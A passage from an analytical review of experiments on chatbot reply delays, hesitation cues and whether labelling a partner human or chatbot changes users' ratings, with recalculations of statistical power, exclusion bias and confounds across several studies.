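The preference for quick answers may also depend on the user's age. For *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) recruited 160 people in Taiwan: 77 students aged 18 to 23 and 83 adults aged 56 to 81. They chatted with a companion chatbot in the messaging app LINE for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The experimenters introduced it as a chatbot, but its replies came from four characters with human names and different personalities, such as Jenny, who was warm, and Anne, who was negative. All four answered every message.

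Some participants received quick replies, and others waited a random 10 to 60 seconds. Wang and Lo give the quick delay as 0.1 seconds in one place and about 3 seconds in another. After the five days, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Average rating (1–7) | Young, quick | Young, delayed | Older, quick | Older, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.11 | 3.29 | 3.89 | 4.20 |
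| Intention to use | 4.33 | 3.43 | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Social presence | 4.06 | 3.83 | 4.46 | 4.65 |

The effect of delay on satisfaction varied with age (p < 0.01). The interaction was only marginal for intention to use (p = 0.075) and not significant for social presence.

Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed replies, but their data don't clearly support this. The older group's satisfaction was 0.31 points higher with the delay, but judging by the published averages and spreads, that gain is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance. The older group's intention to use the chatbot was slightly lower with the delay. It is safer to conclude that the older participants didn't mind waiting, while the students did. The students' satisfaction fell by 0.82 points, about three times the standard error.

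Wang and Lo attribute the difference partly to older people processing information more slowly, which makes a slower conversation more comfortable for them. Experience with chatbots is another possible reason. In the Karlsruhe study by Gnewuch and colleagues, people who had never used a chatbot responded well to a delay, and such people may have been more common among the retired participants in Taiwan. Wang and Lo did not include earlier chatbot use in their analysis, so their results do not separate the effects of age and experience.

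### Misleading users about effort

Users who are told that they are talking to an AI can still be wrong about why its answer took so long. In the NYU experiment, the program held back text on a timer, so a participant who waited 20 seconds and concluded that the AI was thinking hard was wrong about most of that time. The experimenters explained the purpose of the study to participants afterwards, but a company that slowed its product in the same way might never explain the delay to its users.

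The technology writer Mike Elgan objects to deliberately delaying AI answers. In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (2026), he accuses the NYU researchers of being willing to trick people into believing that an AI considers their questions as a person would. He thinks people who see AI as a tool want the fastest possible answer, and only those who see it as a kind of person take slowness as a good sign.

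One of Elgan's examples counts against that distinction. Some background-check websites show a long, fake progress bar so that customers will value the report more and pay for it. Nobody thinks such a website is a person, but the progress bar makes its search look laborious. People can overestimate the effort behind an answer even when they know a machine produced it, so telling them that they are talking to an AI may do little to prevent this.

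Users are more likely to mistake an added delay for extra computation because some delays do come from it. Several AI services offer a slower mode in which the model reasons longer before it answers, and its answers are often more accurate. If designers add similar delays to quick answers, users can no longer tell from the wait how much work the system did.

Tan and colleagues also discuss "positive friction", small slowdowns meant to give users time to reflect instead of accepting an answer automatically. Their data offer little support for this benefit, since only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using the time productively, for instance to plan their next question. Trust ratings in the experiment did not differ significantly between the three waiting times, so the data also do not confirm Elgan's warning that slow answers will make people trust AI more.

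Nobody graded the actual quality of the text, so it is also unclear whether users overrated the slow answers or underrated the quick ones. If users underrate quick answers, a pause could make their ratings more accurate, but only by giving them a false reason to think better of the answer.

Tan and colleagues recommend that designers who use timing to influence users' impressions tell users about the timing or let them control it. They also mention a taxonomy of deceptive designs that calls staged hesitation "performative deliberation". It is unclear whether a pause would still improve ratings once users knew it was artificial. The Delft explanations are not evidence either way, because they presented the delay as real work. A better test would tell half of the participants that the answer is ready and that the system is waiting on a timer. If the pause no longer led them to give higher ratings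 for thoughtfulness, its benefit would depend on a false belief about effort.

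## The same shop chat labelled human or chatbot

Almost all the experiments so far told participants that their partner was a machine, so they cannot show whether people judge a person's pauses the same way. Zijian Lew and Joseph Walther of the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested this by showing people the same shop chat and telling some that an employee was answering the customer and others that a chatbot was.

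### What people expected from each partner

In their pilot survey, Lew and Walther asked 97 Americans to imagine chatting with a salesperson on a shopping website and, separately, with a chatbot. Participants rated how much they expected certain behaviour from each on a scale of 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal).

| Average expectation (1–7) | Salesperson | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Quick replies | 5.17 | 5.63 |
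| Personal, attentive replies | 5.76 | 4.26 |
| Unscripted replies | 4.54 | 2.70 |

People in the survey expected fairly quick replies from a salesperson, whereas Lew and Walther had assumed that people do not expect fast replies from humans. Respondents expected the chatbot to be faster, but only by 0.46 points. A long wait should therefore disappoint customers with either partner, and only slightly more with a chatbot. The gap in expected personal attention was three times as large.

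Lew and Walther used expectancy violations theory to predict that a slow chatbot would score lower than an equally slow human, but saw no reason for a fast chatbot and a fast human to differ. They also expected a chatbot that paid close attention to the customer's words to score higher than a human who wrote the same replies, because its attentiveness would be a pleasant surprise.

### Eight versions of one chat

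The main study analysed data from 258 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each watched a simulated chat between a customer and a representative called Ro on an invented shoe shop's website. The eight versions of the chat combined two labels (employee or chatbot), two delays and two styles of reply.

Ro answered each message after either 8 or 40 seconds, delays taken from an earlier experiment on human sales agents, *Interactivity in online chat* (Lew, Walther and colleagues, 2018). The quick version lasted about 2 minutes 15 seconds and the slow one about 6 minutes, and a timer stopped participants from skipping ahead.

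The two styles differed in how closely Ro's replies followed what the customer had written. For example, the customer says his company has moved him to Singapore, where he can't find shoes in size 10E. In the responsive version, Ro says it cannot see Singapore's stock and so doesn't know whether a 10E is available. In the less responsive version, Ro says it cannot see every region's stock and suggests contacting the local team. The customer buys nothing in any version.

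Participants rated Ro's credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill), task attraction (whether they would rely on Ro to get things done) and social attraction (whether Ro seemed pleasant company).

| Average rating (1–7) | Responsive, 8 s | Responsive, 40 s | Less responsive, 8 s | Less responsive, 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.13 | 3.92 | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.73 | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
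| Goodwill | 5.21 | 4.12 | 3.91 | 3.67 |
| Task attraction | 5.19 | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Social attraction | 4.48 | 3.40 | 3.56 | 3.19 |

Quick, responsive replies scored highest on every measure, and the other three combinations did not differ significantly from each other. Responsiveness raised Ro's competence score by a full point, but only when the replies were quick. In the earlier experiment with human agents, the effect of a delay also depended on how responsive the replies were.

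The label mattered for only one of the five ratings.

| Average rating (1–7) | Employee | Chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.35 | 4.24 | 0.11 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.01 | 4.85 | 0.16 |
| Goodwill | 4.27 | 4.21 | 0.06 |
| Task attraction | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.15 |
| Social attraction | 4.06 | 3.30 | 0.76 |

Lew and Walther found no significant interaction between the label and the delay, or between the label and the style of reply.

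### What the ratings mean for the theories

The credibility ratings fit social response theory, since participants rated the same conduct about equally whether the partner was labelled human or chatbot. The gap in competence ratings has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 points, which rules out a large advantage for the human label. However, slow replies lowered the ratings of responsive partners despite resembling human timing, whether participants thought they were watching a person or a program.

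Social attraction is harder for the theory to explain, because participants preferred the supposed employee even though the chatbot wrote the same words at the same speed. The agency assumption, that a human partner always has more social influence, explains this preference better. Lew and Walther distinguish between what a partner does for people and how people relate to it. A customer can judge an answer about shoe sizes without thinking about who wrote it, but has to consider who wrote it when judging whether Ro could be a friend.

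The wording of the questions may exaggerate the gap, as Appel and colleagues suspected of their own social presence scale. One statement was "I think Ro could be a friend of mine", which is hard to agree with about a chatbot, however pleasant the chat. But newer research also suggests that people respond less favourably to a chatbot socially when they know it is a machine. In *When customers know it's AI*, an experiment on handling customer service complaints, people found a language model's simulated empathy inauthentic, and those more familiar with such systems were more critical.

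The results supported neither prediction from expectancy violations theory, but those predictions covered only surprises from chatbots. If a quick employee is also a pleasant surprise, the theory can predict higher ratings for humans overall and no interaction. The social attraction ratings are consistent with this, but the credibility ratings showed no clear advantage for humans.

Lew and Walther suggest other reasons the theory may have failed here. In Burgoon's version, the effect of a surprise also depends on how rewarding the partner is to deal with, and a shop assistant in a chat window may matter too little to people. The failed shopping trip may also have affected the ratings more than Ro's timing did.

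### Watching a chat and waiting in one

Participants watched another customer's conversation, so nobody had to wait for an answer they needed. Lew and Walther cite research in which people who observed a conversation judged it much as those who took part did, and a recording ensures that everyone sees the same thing. But they suspect that people who chat themselves would pay more attention to whether their partner met their expectations. In Seitz's hotel experiments, delays counted against a chatbot more when people sat through them than when they watched a video.

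A later experiment with live chats did find that the effect of a cue depended on the label. In *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), patients chatted with a human doctor, an AI doctor or a human doctor assisted by AI. When the AI doctor used information about the patient's social life, patients thought it had made more effort and were more satisfied, but only if they could activate a privacy control. Patients seemed to feel close to the human doctors without such messages.

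Even the "fast" delay in the shoe shop, 8 seconds, was slow for a chatbot. It is more than three times the average delay that Gnewuch and colleagues added to make their chatbot seem more human. Lew and Walther chose both delays by human standards and concede that 8 seconds may be too slow for a chatbot and 40 too slow for any online shop. If so, both versions of the chatbot fell short of people's expectations, and the experiment never compared an expected speed with an unexpected one.

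The expectations Lew and Walther measured are probably also outdated. In the NYU experiment by Tan and colleagues, trust in an AI assistant stayed high even after 20-second waits, although one participant wondered whether the internet connection had dropped.

### How large an interaction the study could detect

The most important result here is that the study found no interaction between label and delay. The strength of this evidence depends on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of finding a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

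The 258 participants divide into four groups of about 64: employee or chatbot, quick or slow. Estimating the interaction takes all four averages. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the interaction is σ × √(4 ÷ 64), or a quarter of σ. As the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. The smallest interaction the study could reliably detect is therefore:

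2.8 × √(4 ÷ 64) = 0.7 standard deviations

The standard deviation of competence ratings within groups was about 1.34, so for an interaction this large, the delay would have to lower the chatbot's rating by 0.94 points more than the employee's on the 7-point scale. The table shows the results for smaller interactions.

| True interaction (standard deviations) | In points of competence | Chance of finding it with 258 people | People needed for 80% power |
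|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 13% | about 3,140 |
| 0.35 | 0.47 | 29% | about 1,020 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 52% | about 500 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 80% | about 260 |

Interactions of about half a point are plausible. In Seitz's video experiment, a slow hotel chat scored half a point lower when people thought they were watching a chatbot answer rather than a human. Lew and Walther predicted no gap between the fast human and chatbot partners, so a half-point gap between the slow ones would be a half-point interaction. Their study had only about a 30% chance of detecting an interaction that size in competence.

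Lew and Walther thought it unlikely that the study was too small, because it detected the label's effect on social attraction and the interaction between delay and responsiveness on all five ratings. They note that a test of label and delay has the same degrees of freedom as the test of that interaction, meaning that it compares the same number of groups.

The two interaction tests are about equally precise, but power also depends on the size of the effect. The delay lowered competence ratings by 1.21 points with responsive replies and by 0.17 with less responsive ones. The interaction is therefore 1.04 points, or nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which is slightly above the size the study could reliably detect. Finding it shows that the study could detect very large interactions, but doesn't show that it could detect a moderate one. The five significant results are also not separate confirmations,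 since the same people gave all the ratings and someone who finds Ro competent will probably also find Ro trustworthy.

The label's effect on social attraction supports their argument even less. That effect was 4.3 standard errors from zero, but an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. An interaction half as large would therefore be only about 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero, and the study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

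*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* shows that the required sample also depends on the shape of the interaction. A label that reverses the effect of a delay is easier to detect than one that only weakens it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if a study with two groups needs 100 people to find an effect, a study with four groups needs 800 to show that a second factor reduces it by 70%.

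The article does not give the average ratings for each combination of label and delay, so readers cannot tell whether the delay lowered ratings slightly more when the chat was labelled a chatbot than when it was labelled human. They can safely conclude only that the label did not change the delay's effect by a point or more.

### The participants who missed the label

Lew and Walther recruited 485 people, of whom 74 dropped out. Another 115 could not remember whether Ro was an employee or a chatbot, or remembered wrongly. Lew and Walther excluded them from the remaining 411, along with people who failed attention checks or seemed to have taken part twice. Some were excluded for more than one of these reasons.

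Leaving out people who fail a check on what they watched can bias an experiment's results, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the label or the delay affects who passes the check, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

For example, some viewers of the slow, responsive chatbot may find it so human that they later remember it as an employee. Excluding them removes the people on whom the human-like cue worked best. People may also forget the label more often after a six-minute chat than after a two-minute one. Aronow and colleagues use different exposure times as an example of how a treatment can affect who passes the check.

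Reply speed can also affect whether people think they are chatting with a human or a chatbot. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with more than 250,000 customer service chats. When a chatbot failed and passed a customer on to a human, a very quick reply from the human made the customer suspect that the chatbot was still answering. Slower replies improved customers' mood.

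Lew and Walther don't say how many people missed each label. Even equal numbers would not remove the problem, because different kinds of people may miss different labels. The numbers can also differ greatly between labels. In a medical experiment that Walther co-authored, described in UC Santa Barbara's *Paging Doctor Robot?*, about 78% of the participants with a supposedly human doctor believed they were talking to an AI.

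Aronow and colleagues also give a formula for the worst case. If 28% of participants missed each label, the overall rate in the shoe-shop study, then up to 39% (0.28 ÷ 0.72) of the people who passed under one label might have failed under the other. If those people were always the most generous or the harshest raters, each label's average could be off by about 0.63 standard deviations, and the gap between the labels by twice that. The gap in social attraction was 0.53 standard deviations, so exclusions could in principle account for all of it, but this is unlikely because it would take an extreme pattern of forgetting. Exclusions could much more easily create or hide a small interaction between label and delay.

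Researchers can avoid the bias by analysing everyone according to the label they were shown, or by checking attention before participants see the label. But if they keep everyone, people who never noticed the label dilute its measured effect. Lew and Walther could have reported the results with and without exclusions.

### Slow predictions from colleagues and algorithms

Other experiments did find a strong interaction between label and delay, though not in chats. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In one, 486 people imagined they worked in sales and had to predict product sales. Each consulted either a colleague or a statistical algorithm, and learned that some predictions had come quickly and others after a long wait. They rated the accuracy of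 each prediction from 1 to 7.

| Average accuracy rating (1–7) | Quick prediction | Slow prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 | +1.51 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 | −0.22 |

The interaction is 1.73 points, and the shoe-shop study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size. Participants took a long wait as a sign of effort from both the colleague and the algorithm, but only the colleague's effort made them think the prediction was more accurate. About 81% said predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm.

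Participants in these studies usually saw both quick and slow predictions from the same partner, which makes the difference in timing much more noticeable. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each person saw, slowness still helped the human but no longer affected the algorithm. This comparison is closer to the shoe-shop study, where each person saw one speed, yet the results for humans still conflict. A delay made the colleague's forecast seem more accurate but the responsive shop employee seem less competent.

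The difficulty of the task may explain this. In two further studies, Efendić and colleagues told participants whether each prediction was easy or difficult. Participants judged slow predictions more accurate when the task was difficult, whether a human or an algorithm had made them. In one of the studies, they also judged slow predictions less accurate when the task was easy. Checking whether a shop has size 10E is easy for an employee and for a chatbot, so customers have no reason to take a 40-second wait as a sign of care from either.

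## One hidden operator behind both labels: experiments of 2012 and 2019

Participants in the shoe-shop experiment watched a recording, so they read the same words under both labels. Live conversation is harder to control. An employee and a chatbot differ in what they write, how fast they write it and how often they misunderstand, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of knowing whether the other party is a person or a machine.

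A hidden operator produces the messages under both labels, so the experimenter changes only how the operator is introduced. If people then respond differently to the two labels, the content of the messages cannot be the reason.

The method works less well when the operator's behavior doesn't fit the label. An operator who can only trigger fixed sentences treats everyone alike, but seems oddly unresponsive when labeled human. An operator who writes freely is convincing as a human but, at least by the standards of 2019, suspiciously good for a chatbot, and may also treat the two groups differently without meaning to.

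### An animated listener under two labels

Von der Pütten and colleagues used fixed sentences in their 2010 experiment with 83 people from the Los Angeles area. An animated woman on a large screen asked each participant about their most special experience the day before, the characteristics they were most proud of and the biggest disappointment in their life. Participants answered aloud.

The experimenters told half of the participants that the woman was a software program. They told the others that she copied the head and body movements of a second participant in another room, who did not exist. An experimenter started each question by hand, and the voice was a recording of a real woman, which helped keep up the illusion. To explain why the partner would never reply, the instructions said that the second participant had been told to ask three questions, listen and answer none.

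The experiment also varied one human-like cue. For half of the people under each label, the character nodded while they spoke and again when they finished. For the rest, she breathed, blinked and shifted her posture but otherwise stared at them.

Nodding affected three of about 20 measures. People said almost twice as much to the nodding character, an average of 226 words against 119, and felt more strongly that they and she were aware of each other. They also found her weaker and more naive. The researchers attributed that impression to her nodding at everything, which made her seem submissive.

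The label had a significant effect on one of the 20 measures. People who thought they were talking to software felt more scared and ashamed afterwards, by about half a standard deviation. This may be a fluke, because 20 measures tested at the usual 5% threshold produce one significant result on average by chance. Chance would produce three or more only about 8% of the time if the measures were independent, which they are not quite.

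Von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that their results fit the revised social response theory better than Blascovich's threshold model. The threshold model predicts that the staring software would stand out from the other three groups, but they found no such interaction. However, with about 20 people per group, their interaction test could reliably detect such a gap only if it was larger than about 1.2 standard deviations.

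### Text window or animated character

Every participant in the 2010 experiment saw a human-like figure, so the experiment could not show how people respond when there are almost no cues. Appel and colleagues, who included von der Pütten, therefore compared the animated character with questions shown as text on a screen. Their 90 participants got the same three questions as before and again answered aloud, even those who saw only text.

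The experimenters told those in the "human" groups that the participant next door could see them on live video, and that the character's face was blank because the system could not copy facial expressions. In the text groups, a bare window with a question in it would not have looked like a chat with a person, so the experimenters gave the supposed human a more convincing interface. The two labels therefore came with different screens.

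| What the experimenters said | Text groups | Character groups |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a computer program | Plain text window | Character that speaks and nods |
| The partner is another participant | Messenger-style window with a "send" button, a wait of 15 to 30 seconds before the next question and the notice "participant is typing" | The same character |

Everyone spoke their answers, so nobody used the text field or the button. Both were there to make the window look like a working messenger, and the wait represented the time the other person needed to type.

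The label affected one of 20 measures, social presence, which averaged 4.18 among people who thought they had a human partner and 3.24 among those who thought they had a computer. The interface affected three measures: compared with the text groups, people who met the character had a stronger sense of mutual awareness, judged their partner less negatively and said they paid it more attention. Neither factor changed how much people said, how often they hesitated or how personal their answers were, and the two factors did not interact.

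Appel and colleagues took this as better support for social response theory than for the agency assumption. The interface had three significant effects and the label had one, but that count exaggerates the contrast. A strict correction for 20 measures lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. The label's effect on social presence (p = 0.001) and the interface's effect on mutual awareness (p < 0.001) pass, but the interface's other two effects (p = 0.036 and p = 0.010) do not. The two remaining effects are fairly similar in size.

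The label may still affect the 19 measures on which the study found no effect. With 45 people under each label, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. It may also have missed the kinds of behaviour that a label changes, because Appel and colleagues filmed every session but analysed only what people said. They describe an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund in which people smiled more and used more filler sounds with a supposedly human interviewer than with a supposed computer, although they rated the two alike. Appel and colleagues recommend that later studies also look at nonverbal behaviour.

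Appel and colleagues also had doubts about the interface effects. A written question stayed on the screen until the participant answered it, while a spoken one was gone in a few seconds, so people may have paid more attention to the character to avoid missing the question. The character also nodded throughout as feedback, while the text window gave none. They suggest showing text users an hourglass or a recording light to even this out.

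### A typing notice for one label only

In the text groups, the delay, the typing notice and the messenger design changed along with the human label. These factors were confounded, meaning that nobody can tell which of them caused a difference. In the character groups, only the introduction differed.

The gap of 0.95 points in social presence therefore mixes two things. Suppose the label adds L points with either interface, and the delay, notice and messenger design together add B points more. Half of the people with a supposed human partner saw these extras, so:

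L + B ÷ 2 = 0.95

If the extras made no difference, the label alone accounted for 0.95 points. If they added one point, the label accounted for 0.45, and if they added 1.9, it had no effect. The extras could also have had a negative effect, since people may dislike waiting 15 to 30 seconds for a question, and the label would then account for more than 0.95 points.

The article gives averages for each label and for each interface but not for the four groups, so readers can't work out B. An effect of the extras should have appeared as an interaction, with a larger gap between the labels in the text groups than in the character groups. But the study could reliably detect only interactions of about 1.65 points or more on this scale, far more than the whole effect of the label. If the extras had added one point, the study would have had about a 40% chance of detecting the difference.

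Appel and colleagues suspected that the gap came instead from the wording of the social presence scale, which asks about "another person" and so invites low ratings for a computer. But von der Pütten and colleagues had used the same five-item scale two years earlier, and the label made no significant difference to the ratings, a difficulty that Appel and colleagues do not discuss. If wording alone produced the gap, it should have produced one in 2010 too. The 2010 study had nearly a 90% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in 2012, although gaps found in small studies are often overestimates.

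Two differences between the experiments might explain the rise in social presence, though it could also be due to chance. In 2010, the supposed partner saw participants only as an animated figure, while in 2012 it watched them on live video, which may have made it feel more like company. The 2012 experiment also added text groups, in which a delay and a typing notice accompanied the human label.

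Separating the effect of the label from that of the typing cues would require either six groups instead of four or dropping the character. Researchers could show the text window with and without the delay and typing notice, and in each version tell some people that their partner is a human and others that it is a computer. The most interesting group would be the people who see a "computer" typing, because social response theory predicts that the cues should work there as well.

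### How later papers cite the delay

Later research on chatbot timing cites the study for its delay. Gnewuch and colleagues cite it both as an example of a chatbot with a static delay and as evidence that instant replies make a conversation feel less natural. *Beyond Words* cites it as showing that people find chatbots with static delays more human-like, and feel more social presence with them, than with chatbots that reply almost instantly.

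The experiment supports neither use. It did not compare the same partner replying with and without a delay, so it could not measure what a delay does. The experimenters added the delay to make the conversation feel more natural, describing the aim as "a feeling of real-time conversation", but they never tested whether it had this effect.

The delay wasn't clearly static either, since it lasted between 15 and 30 seconds and the article doesn't explain what determined its length. *Beyond Words* also says that findings on delays come from people who knew they were talking to a machine. That is true of the Karlsruhe experiments it cites for this claim, but in the study by Appel and colleagues, only people who thought they were talking to a human had to wait.

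These citations barely weaken the Karlsruhe study, which compared instant, static and dynamic replies itself, but they make the evidence for static delays look broader than it is. The cited study does not belong in a count of studies in which a fixed wait made a chatbot seem more human to people who knew it was a chatbot.

### Buying a camera from a human or a "chatbot"

In *Humanizing chatbots*, Go and Sundar (2019) had a human operator chat with every participant. They recruited 141 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom signed up for a time slot, presumably because an operator had to be available. The participants imagined that they were buying a digital camera as a birthday present for a friend, visited an online camera shop and used its live chat.

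The experiment varied whether a message in the chat announced a chatbot or a person, whether the partner had a human-like picture or just a speech bubble, and how interactive the replies were, meaning how much they took up what the customer had written. According to Penn State's account of the study, *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, the more interactive partner differed only in repeating part of the customer's message. If a customer asked for something small enough for a handbag, for example, the operator might begin with "Small enough for a handbag" before suggesting a model.

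In the 2019 experiment, the label, the picture and the style of reply varied independently, unlike the label and the typing notice in 2012. Each label appeared equally often with both pictures and both styles, so neither the picture nor the style can explain a difference in how users responded to the labels.

Go and Sundar found that interactive replies made up for the lack of a human-like picture. The two accounts of the study differ on whether the reverse is true. According to the article's highlights, a human-like picture makes up for less interactive replies. According to the university's account, that combination disappointed people, who responded better to a less interactive partner without a human face. Sundar's explanation in that account is that a human-like picture raises expectations, which the conversation then fails to meet. Both accounts could be right if they refer to different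 ratings, since a face might make a partner seem more human but also make a less interactive conversation more disappointing.

The sample was small for a design with three factors. With eight groups of about 18 people, the study could reliably detect one factor changing another's effect only if the change was nearly a full standard deviation. An interaction among all three factors would have to be almost two standard deviations. Interactions that reach significance in such a small study are probably overestimated, so the direction of Go and Sundar's findings is more trustworthy than their size.

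### The label as a standard

Go and Sundar's findings on expectations bear most directly on disclosure. People expected more interactivity under the "human" label, and the label and the style of reply together produced an expectancy violation effect. In the university's account, Go explains that people form particular expectations as soon as they learn whether they will be talking to a human or a machine.

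Here the label sets the standard by which people judge the partner's conduct, whereas under the agency assumption a partner believed to be human has more influence however it behaves. In the pilot survey for the shoe-shop experiment, people expected far more personal attention from a salesperson than from a chatbot. The same moderately attentive messages can therefore fall short of expectations when the partner is labelled a salesperson and exceed them when it is labelled a chatbot.

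The chatbot label may lower the standard for some cues and raise it for others. The same survey found that people expected chatbots to reply slightly faster than salespeople. Calling a partner a chatbot should then make customers easier to please with an attentive reply and harder to please with a slow one. A company that announces its chatbot and adds human-like pauses would benefit from the lower standard for attentiveness but lose from the higher standard for speed.

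We can't tell from Go and Sundar's results whether this happens, because the hidden operator probably introduced an uncontrolled cue. The operator had to read each message and type or paste an answer, so the supposed chatbot presumably replied at something like human speed. If customers thought that was slow for a chatbot, their disappointment would count as an effect of the "chatbot" label. Appel and colleagues gave the typing delay only to the supposed human, whereas here both partners must have had one. Neither design included a chatbot that replied as fast as a chatbot can.

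A human operator can also make people doubt the machine label. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* analyzed data from 92 women who used a chatbot called HeartBot and found that those who rated its messages as more human-like were more likely to identify it as a human. The direction of cause is uncertain, since women who already took it for a human may have rated its messages as more human-like for that reason. But if human-sounding messages do create this belief, some of the camera shoppers with an attentive "chatbot" may have correctly suspected a person. They would then have judged it by the standard for people, which would weaken any effect of the label.

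Since 2019, the label "chatbot" may also have gone from lowering people's expectations to raising them. Go and Sundar suggest that an operator can benefit from admitting that its agent is a machine, because a chatbot that converses well will exceed people's expectations. Their participants knew the stilted customer service chatbots of the time, and a program that picked up their own words may well have impressed them. People who now talk to language models every day probably take this for granted. They may expect a chatbot to reply at once and miss nothing, in which case the same admission would make an ordinary shop chatbot look worse.

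## Hesitation and self-correction when the partner's nature is withheld

Researchers can avoid the expectations that come with a label by not telling participants what their partner is. In *Beyond Words*, Jijie Zhou and Yuhan Hu withheld this information to test whether a chatbot seems more natural and likeable when it pauses over words and corrects itself, as people do when they type.

### A program that imitates typing

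A language model writes the whole reply before Zhou and Hu's program displays it letter by letter behind a flashing cursor. Four settings control the rhythm: the time per letter typed, the pause before each word, the time per letter deleted and the speed at which the cursor moves back through the text. The program draws each wait from a normal distribution around the setting, so most waits are close to the setting and a few are much shorter or longer.

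To imitate self-editing, the program adds flaws to the finished reply and then corrects them while the user watches. It can type a synonym and replace it with the model's original word, add an unnecessary word and delete it, leave something out and insert it later, or make a typing error and fix it. The operator sets what share of the sentences the program edits, and what share of the words within those sentences. The program never edits the same item twice.

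If the program takes 0.1 seconds per letter and pauses for 0.3 seconds before each word, the reply "I really enjoy long hikes" (21 letters, five words) takes 3.6 seconds on average. If the program picks "enjoy" for editing, it might first type "like" and delete it at 0.05 seconds per letter, which adds 0.6 seconds.

The program makes its edits at random, so its corrections may not improve the text. People usually correct themselves because they have noticed a mistake or thought of a better word. Zhou and Hu concede that some of the words the program inserted looked irrelevant or unnatural in context.

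### Blue, Green and Red

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the replies for all three partners. Blue typed quickly and without interruption, Green hesitated, and Red both hesitated and edited its text. Participants chatted with each partner about hobbies as if they had just met online, in varying order and for up to five messages. The instructions called each one a "partner". To make a human partner plausible, a fake notice before every chat announced a connection time of between 5 and 15 seconds.

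The researchers recruited 20 people through emails and personal messages but analysed only 11, mainly because several of the others had not finished all three chats. If the slow partners drove some of them away, the remaining participants were the more patient ones, which is the kind of bias Aronow and colleagues describe.

| Average rating (1–5) | Blue: plain typing | Green: hesitation | Red: hesitation and self-editing |
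|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 2.46 | 1.73 | 2.91 |
| Naturalness | 2.91 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
| Response time | 4.55 | 3.46 | 3.82 |

Six participants liked Red best, three preferred Blue and two preferred Green. Zhou and Hu conclude that self-editing is a promising way to make chatbots seem more human, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 11 participants, such an experiment can reliably detect an average difference between two partners only if it is nearly as large as its standard deviation across participants. The vote for Red is also weak evidence, because Red would have received six or more votes about 12% of the time if everyone had picked a favourite at random.

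Red both hesitated and self-edited, and no partner self-edited without hesitating, so the experiment can't show the effect of self-editing alone. Even Red scored just below the middle of the scale for human-likeness.

### Uneven replies

Participants complained about Green mostly because of what it wrote. It repeated their own words back to them, did not ask follow-up questions and, in a chat about tennis, gave the same answer several times. Hesitation cannot have caused any of this, since the same model wrote for all three partners. Zhou and Hu suspect their own set-up, which limited reply length and reset the model between requests, so it may have lost track of the conversation. In chats of five messages, two or three bad replies could have lowered Green's ratings however it typed.

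The engagement data have a similar weakness. Participants wrote an average of 62 words to Red and 49 to Green, and their chats lasted an average of 239 and 162 seconds. But a partner that types, deletes and retypes takes longer by design. Participants' word counts also closely followed their partner's, rising by about two words for every three more the partner wrote. If the model happened to give Red longer replies, that alone could explain why people wrote more to it.

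### What changes when users detect a machine

Zhou and Hu suspect that once participants realised they were talking to a machine, they unconsciously changed their criteria, caring more about usefulness and accuracy and expecting faster replies, so a pause that had seemed thoughtful would now seem slow. Odd replies probably revealed that the partners were machines. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered "hi" at length, which people rarely do.

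The participants' comments show that some of them had doubts. One wrote that Green did not act like a human. Another, who evidently knew how language models work, recommended hiding the "intermediate output of the autoregressive model". A third called Green "him". These comments are the only evidence of what participants believed, because Zhou and Hu, unlike Fadaei and colleagues, do not report asking participants whether they thought their partner was human. The ratings of human-likeness can't replace that question.

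The change of criteria is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. The change may also depend on what the machine is for. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) found that people rarely mistook an AI exercise partner called Alex for a human. They judged it by whether its style, tone and responses suited an AI companion, and some found it warm. A pause might do less harm to such a companion than to a shop's chatbot.

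Suspicion can also carry over from one chat to the next. Someone who recognises Green as a program will probably be more sceptical of Red, even if Red would have been convincing on its own. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly over the three partners but does not remove it.

### Separating the cue from the guess

A little algebra separates a cue's direct effect on ratings from the effect it has by changing people's guesses about the partner.

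Let p0 be the share of participants who believe that the partner is human when it types plainly, and p1 the share when it hesitates. Among these people, the average rating is H0 without the hesitation and H1 with it. Among those who believe that the partner is a machine, it is M0 without and M1 with. For simplicity, nobody is undecided. The overall averages are:

Without the cue: p0 × H0 + (1 − p0) × M0

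With the cue: p1 × H1 + (1 − p1) × M1

Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives the effect that the experimenter observes:

p0 × (H1 − H0) + (1 − p0) × (M1 − M0) + (p1 − p0) × (H1 − M1)

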